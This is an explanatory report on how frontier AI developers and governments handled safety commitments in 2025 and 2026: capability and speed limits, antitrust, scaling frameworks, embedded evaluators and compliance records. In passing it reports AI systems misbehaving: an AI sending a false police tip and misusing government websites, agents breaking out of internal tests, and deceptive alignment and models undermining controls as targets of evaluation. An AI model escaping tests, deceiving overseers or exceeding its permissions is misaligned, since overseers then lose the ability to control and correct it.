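The Trump administration largely left AI developers to regulate themselves. On September 29, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry. But *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that President Trump had no interest in new regulations and had endorsed a framework in which the companies would police themselves.

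Within about three weeks, the White House had taken a harder line on security incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites, officials said that developers must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional".

### Limits on time and limits on ability

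On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed ways to slow frontier AI development. Amodei's new essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. VandeHei and Allen report that the speed limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

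If a developer normally takes four months to get from one model to the next, a 60-day wait that delayed all of that work would lengthen the cycle to six months, and the developer would produce two generations a year instead of three. The real effect would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model. Anthropic's voluntary wait, announced the same day, is 14 days. The difference is consistent with Amodei's view that a company can slow down much more when its competitors must do the same, but it also shows how little Anthropic has so far given up voluntarily.

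David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, saying that large companies can absorb the costs of Amodei's plan more easily than start-ups can. The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt many smaller firms.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei's speed limit applies to the time between models. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. A waiting period does not address that worry,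 because a developer that waits 90 days between models can still eventually build an AI that nobody understands.

Limits on ability need a measure of ability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each "token", which may be only part of a word). Perplexity measures how surprised the model is, on average, by the words that actually follow. If the model gave those words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

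perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, if a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

Perplexity has advantages as a measure. To predict the next line of a proof or a computer program, a model has to capture some of the reasoning behind it. Perplexity also falls gradually as models improve, while exam-style tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. A developer can measure perplexity during training, before the model is in use.

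A limit on perplexity also has drawbacks. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has pointed out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, so this kind of training could make a model much better at writing software or solving science problems without lowering its perplexity. A limit might therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Developers normally want low perplexity, but a limit would also give them a reason to raise it, which they could do by training a model to predict the test text badly while leaving its other abilities intact.

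Companies' perplexity scores are also hard to compare unless they use the same text and count words in the same way. A public text may already be in some models' training data, and companies may not want to share private ones. Perplexity is also poorly suited to OpenAI's aim of limiting AI "relative to people", because even language models far weaker than today's were better than people at guessing the next word.

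Perplexity could still be one measure among several despite these objections, and Pachocki's proposal would base the limits only partly on text prediction. But regulators would have to work out how scores relate to specific dangers, since they can't tell from a small fall in perplexity whether a model can now help someone make a virus. They would also need a way to measure safeguards, which is probably harder.

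Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair to the two principles as they stand, because they let the limits move and do not say where the first one lies. The principle could still be useful if someone other than the developers decided when a limit moved. A waiting period is easier to enforce because an inspector needs only to check dates against a record of which models the developer used.

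### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law makes it risky for developers to slow down together unless a law requires it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a mutual promise to improve products more slowly looks like such an agreement. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and that it would help if the government mediated.

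Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed an agreement in public. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They want three times their damages and an order to stop. They do not claim the companies' safety concerns are fake.

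The statements are better evidence of a shared opinion than of an agreement to slow down. On September 12, Altman specifically promised to admit evaluators, which need not delay any product. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, because it shows that the companies were talking privately, though not what they had agreed. Even so, the lawsuit punishes companies for being open, since the plaintiffs would have had much less to quote if the companies had coordinated in secret.

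Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that safety could legally justify such a restriction, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low prices would endanger the public.

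Developers have more room to cooperate in other ways. Sharing a warning about a cyberattack, for example, is much easier to defend than agreeing on how capable next year's models may be. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes already allow more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in July Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for laboratories that share information about threats.

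OpenAI's November proposal of shared limits is on the riskier side of that line if companies adopt the limits by private agreement. A law imposing the same limits would largely remove that risk, because companies would be obeying Congress rather than an agreement among themselves. This is a good argument for legislation even if one trusts the developers' intentions.

### What has converged and what has not

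The developers have converged most on inspection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept some form of outside audit, and Anthropic and OpenAI would both make whistleblower protections compulsory across the industry. Meta is the main exception. Anthropic and OpenAI also increasingly agree on what most needs watching. In June both wanted closer scrutiny of AI that automates AI research, and by the end of November both were proposing ways to restrain frontier AI development.

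Developers have not agreed on who can block a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that evaluators today can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. A developer that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and risks some embarrassment, but one that lets an official block its model could lose its lead. A developer's position on blocking power is therefore better evidence of its governance philosophy than its position on evaluator access.

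International control is even less settled. Amodei has suggested a treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement, modelled on Cold War nuclear arms agreements, though he thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. On November 30 Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Zuckerberg's plan covers cooperation only with the US government. The US has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

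## What has each developer promised to do before building or releasing stronger models?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so American developers mostly set their own rules for what they must do before releasing a stronger model. California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

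### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test any new model more powerful than the best then available before releasing it. The tests would cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others. The companies also promised to protect unreleased weights from theft, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. None of them promised to hold back a model that did badly in a test.

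The evaluator METR proposed a stricter approach the same year, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company would decide in advance which model abilities would require it to add safeguards, and what it would do if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

At the Seoul summit that month, 16 companies, including xAI, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published a framework or a draft in February 2025, which suggests the deadline worked. But the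 signatories set their own thresholds, and nobody outside a company had the authority to judge whether it had crossed one.

### Following one danger through three frameworks

Under a typical framework, the developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, adds safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all apply these steps to biological weapons.

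The three developers set similar thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the lower of two thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) calls a model's ability "High" if the model gives novices with some relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold is based on resources instead of training, and a model meets it if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause severe additional harm.

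All three companies therefore measure what a model adds to what people could already do. The result depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If it compared them with the best current tools, including rivals' models, each new model might seem to add little even as the total danger grew.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and could then make a weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

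Developers test for these abilities by giving models exam questions about laboratory work and asking experts to try to get a complete plan from the models. They also run trials in which some novices can use the model and others can use only the internet. They usually test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a determined user may find a way round the refusals. Passing a fixed test doesn't prove a model is safe, and in 2024 Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model is far enough from the threshold. This lets its staff follow up unexpected signs of danger, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

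Once a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic applies protections it calls ASL-3. Separate programs called classifiers check conversations for dangerous content, though trusted users such as some biologists can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and it protects the model's weights against theft. OpenAI and Google also limit use and secure the weights.

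At the higher threshold, Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry. It thinks every developer at that threshold should have security roughly at Level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, enough to resist most attacks by the world's leading hacking organisations. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to give governments policy advice. It says it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for known weapons, but doesn't say this about new ones.

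### Who decides, and whether rivals matter

| Question | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the final decision? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in most cases | The chief executive or someone he designates, though a board committee can overrule them | Internal governance bodies |
| Would it stop alone? | Yes, if it has a clear lead. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing | Yes, at the Critical level, until it has suitable safeguards | It may pause, but does not promise to |
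| Can rivals' behaviour loosen the rules? | Yes, it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | Yes, on four conditions | Yes, for some measures |
| Does use inside the company count? | Yes, for models much riskier than those it has already reported on | Yes, for major new agents and at the Critical level | Yes, for wide internal use of models that could speed up AI research |

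Management makes the first decision at all three companies. Anthropic's board must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. It must also approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

The last row has become more important since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of internal tests. A model used inside a laboratory can write code, handle secrets and help train its successor before any customer sees it. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously, and Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses much greater risks than earlier ones. This warns outsiders, but Anthropic may already have been using the model for weeks by the time the analysis is published.

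### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

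The pledge had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Under a broader exception, added in a footnote in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's share of the added risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

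Anthropic also narrowed one safeguard just before having to apply it. On May 14, 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to that danger. The argument is fair for novices with biological weapons, but the timing makes it look as though the company fitted the standard to the security it had.

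In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general pledge to pause. When it announced the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also argued in the policy that the danger to society depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

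It now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its commitments about competitors cover three situations:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
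- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to stop in a close race with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and its six-week delay in November 2026 shows that it sometimes will. But pausing is now a matter of judgement, whereas the old policy required it.

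Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, told Time magazine when the rewrite came out that removing fixed thresholds could let danger build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The best defence of the change is that Anthropic was unlikely to keep a promise to stop alone, and that being honest about its intentions is more useful than making a pledge it would abandon under pressure. But the pledge was the part of the policy most likely to cost Anthropic money, and giving it up suggests that the company values staying at the frontier more than pausing alone.

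Anthropic added duties to report on itself. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and say if it has redacted anything. At least 200 employees see the full version. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

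### The threshold for automated research

The term "highly capable" depends on Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined effect is

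3 × 3 = 9

Two such years in a row would give

9 × 9 = 81

So a doubled rate means an 81-fold improvement in one year, not an 18-fold one. The comparison must use the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research, measured over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that a large contribution from AI is not enough if overall progress is steady or slowing, because other obstacles might keep cancelling out the gains. But it counts a doubling that the company expects, as well as one it has observed. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had said the day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not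 meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the November 9 statement was about a single model, while the November 10 announcement was about the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic does not have to halt when the threshold is crossed, but it must work on much stronger security, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use its own AI to search those logs for signs of trouble. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Because the policy applies that term to individual models, Anthropic can expect the threshold to be met and still hold that no current model requires the outside review. Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on December 2.

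### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, used each model's risk rating to limit both its development and its deployment, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower.

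In April 2025 OpenAI changed its labels so that "High" describes a model's ability before safeguards are applied. OpenAI can release such a model if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The old rule, which Fortune (2025) contrasted with the new one, banned releasing any model rated above medium risk. That rating already accounted for safeguards, so the two rules differ less than they appear to. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised to focus more sharply on the most important risks and to strengthen the requirements for reducing them.

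The same update allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

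The clause uses the same reasoning as DeepSeek's comparison with competitors, and one careless company could likewise give every other company a reason to lower its standards. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, at a time when it was losing customers to the rival. Anthropic's 2024 footnote had the same weakness, so the two companies' views were closer on this point than their reputations suggested.

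*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's forum post, found the framework's new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the post objected that OpenAI rarely said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main dangers in 2025. According to Fortune, it planned to deal with political manipulation through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used released models. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices met the requirements of California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. This framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European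 code names the same four risks, so OpenAI probably added manipulation because of regulation, after voluntarily dropping persuasion the year before. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has never made a general pledge to pause, so it has had less to withdraw than developers that did. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, said only that the company might pause deployment or further development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That version covered risks from biology, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and AI research.

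According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Version 2, released in February 2025, added ways to detect and monitor "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The new version also recommended security levels for different abilities. But Google presented some of these measures as advice for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic began separating its own plans from its advice to others a year later.

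Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3 that September and called it Google DeepMind's most comprehensive approach yet. It added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list. It also extended safety reviews to wide internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* followed in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis, considers it an improvement, mainly because it adds a set of capability levels and tightens security. Google now plans for threats from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, whereas Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 a year earlier. The analysis criticises the new governance section as thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with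 little outside accountability. The framework is more specific about what Google would measure than about who would be responsible for halting development or release.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack that Meta had no way to prevent. If a model gave significant help without making the attack possible, Meta would not release it until the company had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" matters for a company that publishes weights, because a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if people can already download an equally dangerous one.

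xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version that August. Unlike most developers, it used numerical targets. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. The second target reflects Musk's belief that a dishonest AI is a dangerous one. Numbers make a promise easier to check, but a model could lie in four out of ten answers and still pass. Both targets also measure how a model behaves in a test, which says little about what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

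Microsoft's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. As written, this is a stronger promise than Anthropic now makes. Amazon said it would not deploy a model that crossed a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards. Neither company usually has the most capable model, so a promise to pause has probably been less of a burden to them than it would be to Anthropic or OpenAI.

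### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers mostly judge their own compliance, so outsiders need some way to check them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that September's White House accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei and Altman had gone further earlier that month, promising evaluators access similar to that of employees.

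In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The company wants its evaluators to hold no shares in it and to understand how tests can mislead. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic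 removed.

Three weeks later, Anthropic had a broader right over one of METR's publications. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended heavily on it. The review may have begun under older terms, but the difference shows why evaluators need to publish the terms for each piece of work.

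OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower and varies by organisation.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
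| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement of an unusual restriction it accepted. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company, which is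 hearing about problems that nobody has written down.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

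Transluce has been particularly open about its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the initial material, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish its results on such models. That is a serious gap, because the agents that escaped OpenAI's tests in the summer did so before release.

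NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but he thinks the programme plausibly meets the weaker White House accord, and he welcomes the choice of evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

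OpenAI's arrangement may be stronger in one respect, because Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Evaluators can't stop a release themselves, so it is very important that someone who can stop it reads their findings before the company removes anything.

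## Have the developers kept their safety promises?

Developers have mostly kept their promises to publish policies and test results, though often late. They have been less reliable about promises that could force them to stop, and four of the largest developers have weakened those promises. Most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to disclose, so a developer's record depends partly on how much it lets outsiders see.

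### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades developers about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 index, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using published documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey sent to each company. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

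Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades. Each graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
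| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

OpenAI's fall is tiny. Its score is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and is still listed as a C+ in the index's text. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and doing more testing. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Some of the movement may be due to the indicators on safety incidents and military use that had been added to the index.

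The grades reflect companies' openness as well as their safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, where no company got above a D+. The four companies that did not answer the survey ranked in the bottom four places. In current harms, the area closest to measuring results, Zhipu and Alibaba both got a C- and Meta got a D-, although Meta ranked above them overall. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

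The institute and some of its reviewers campaign on AI risk, which may explain why the reviewers graded existential safety so harshly. But leaving that area out would not change the order of the top four developers.

The reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a human trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, which would be the most direct test of the thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own. This criticism applies most strongly to Anthropic, which had promised to pause, and least to Google DeepMind, which had said only that it might.

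### How much the frameworks promise

A company can keep a vague promise without doing much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how much twelve developers' frameworks commit them to do. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

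Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low, but the scale is demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. It is fairer to compare each developer with what other AI companies already do. A developer that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

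The gap was widest for oversight, where the best practices would earn 75% but the median company scored 20%. Most companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto on important steps such as pausing development. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint about Meta, whose framework gives its board no power over releases.

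The study scores companies' written commitments, not how well they carry them out. SaferAI helped design the study's benchmark, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own grades on frameworks, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The scores also predate February 2026, when Anthropic removed its general pledge to pause.

Vague wording also makes legal enforcement harder. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine would matter mainly because it would be embarrassing.

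Researchers have tested the older 2023 White House commitments more directly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on whether their public behaviour matched their promises. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores probably understate their security, because the study could count only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reason not to reveal their defences to thieves.

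### Late reports and missed deadlines

Mistral and Zhipu missed the Seoul commitments' February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. Neither had published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. These are among the clearest breaches because outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework.

xAI met the February deadline only with a draft, which promised a final version within three months. That date passed in May 2025 without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels, and the company published the framework in August. In July it had released Grok 4, which it called the world's most intelligent model, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a short report the next month.

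Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety information. It justified the delay by saying the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. Calling a release experimental is a poor excuse when anyone can use the model, because the risk depends on what the model can do and who can use it.

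OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without its own safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. This explanation has some merit, since OpenAI already offered more capable models, but it also shows that a company can narrow a promise by deciding which products it covers.

A more serious accusation followed in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and the framework appeared to require protections against a misaligned model at that level. The company answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also act on their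 own for long periods. That may well be true, but OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written, and companies in that position usually conclude that they have complied.

OpenAI also promised in 2023 to give its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed former employees, that the team never came close to receiving its share. Jan Leike's complaint about scarce computing power supports their account.

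### Models held back

Developers have also given up sales for safety. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations instead of selling it to everyone. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in virtually every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute reports that a single run could cost less than $50. Giving defenders the model first let them fix flaws before attackers had a similarly powerful tool.

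Anthropic released a more heavily safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Because the government imposed these restrictions, they are not evidence for or against the companies' own restraint.

No rule required Anthropic's decision on Mythos, which cost the company revenue. The decision also won it a good deal of publicity, and a careless release could have exposed it to lawsuits. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 and Anthropic's six-week delay in November also suggest that both companies will sometimes accept a disadvantage. However, all of these decisions were voluntary, so they offer limited assurance about what either company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

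A developer can also use a model that it withholds from customers. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude.

### METR's findings on Anthropic

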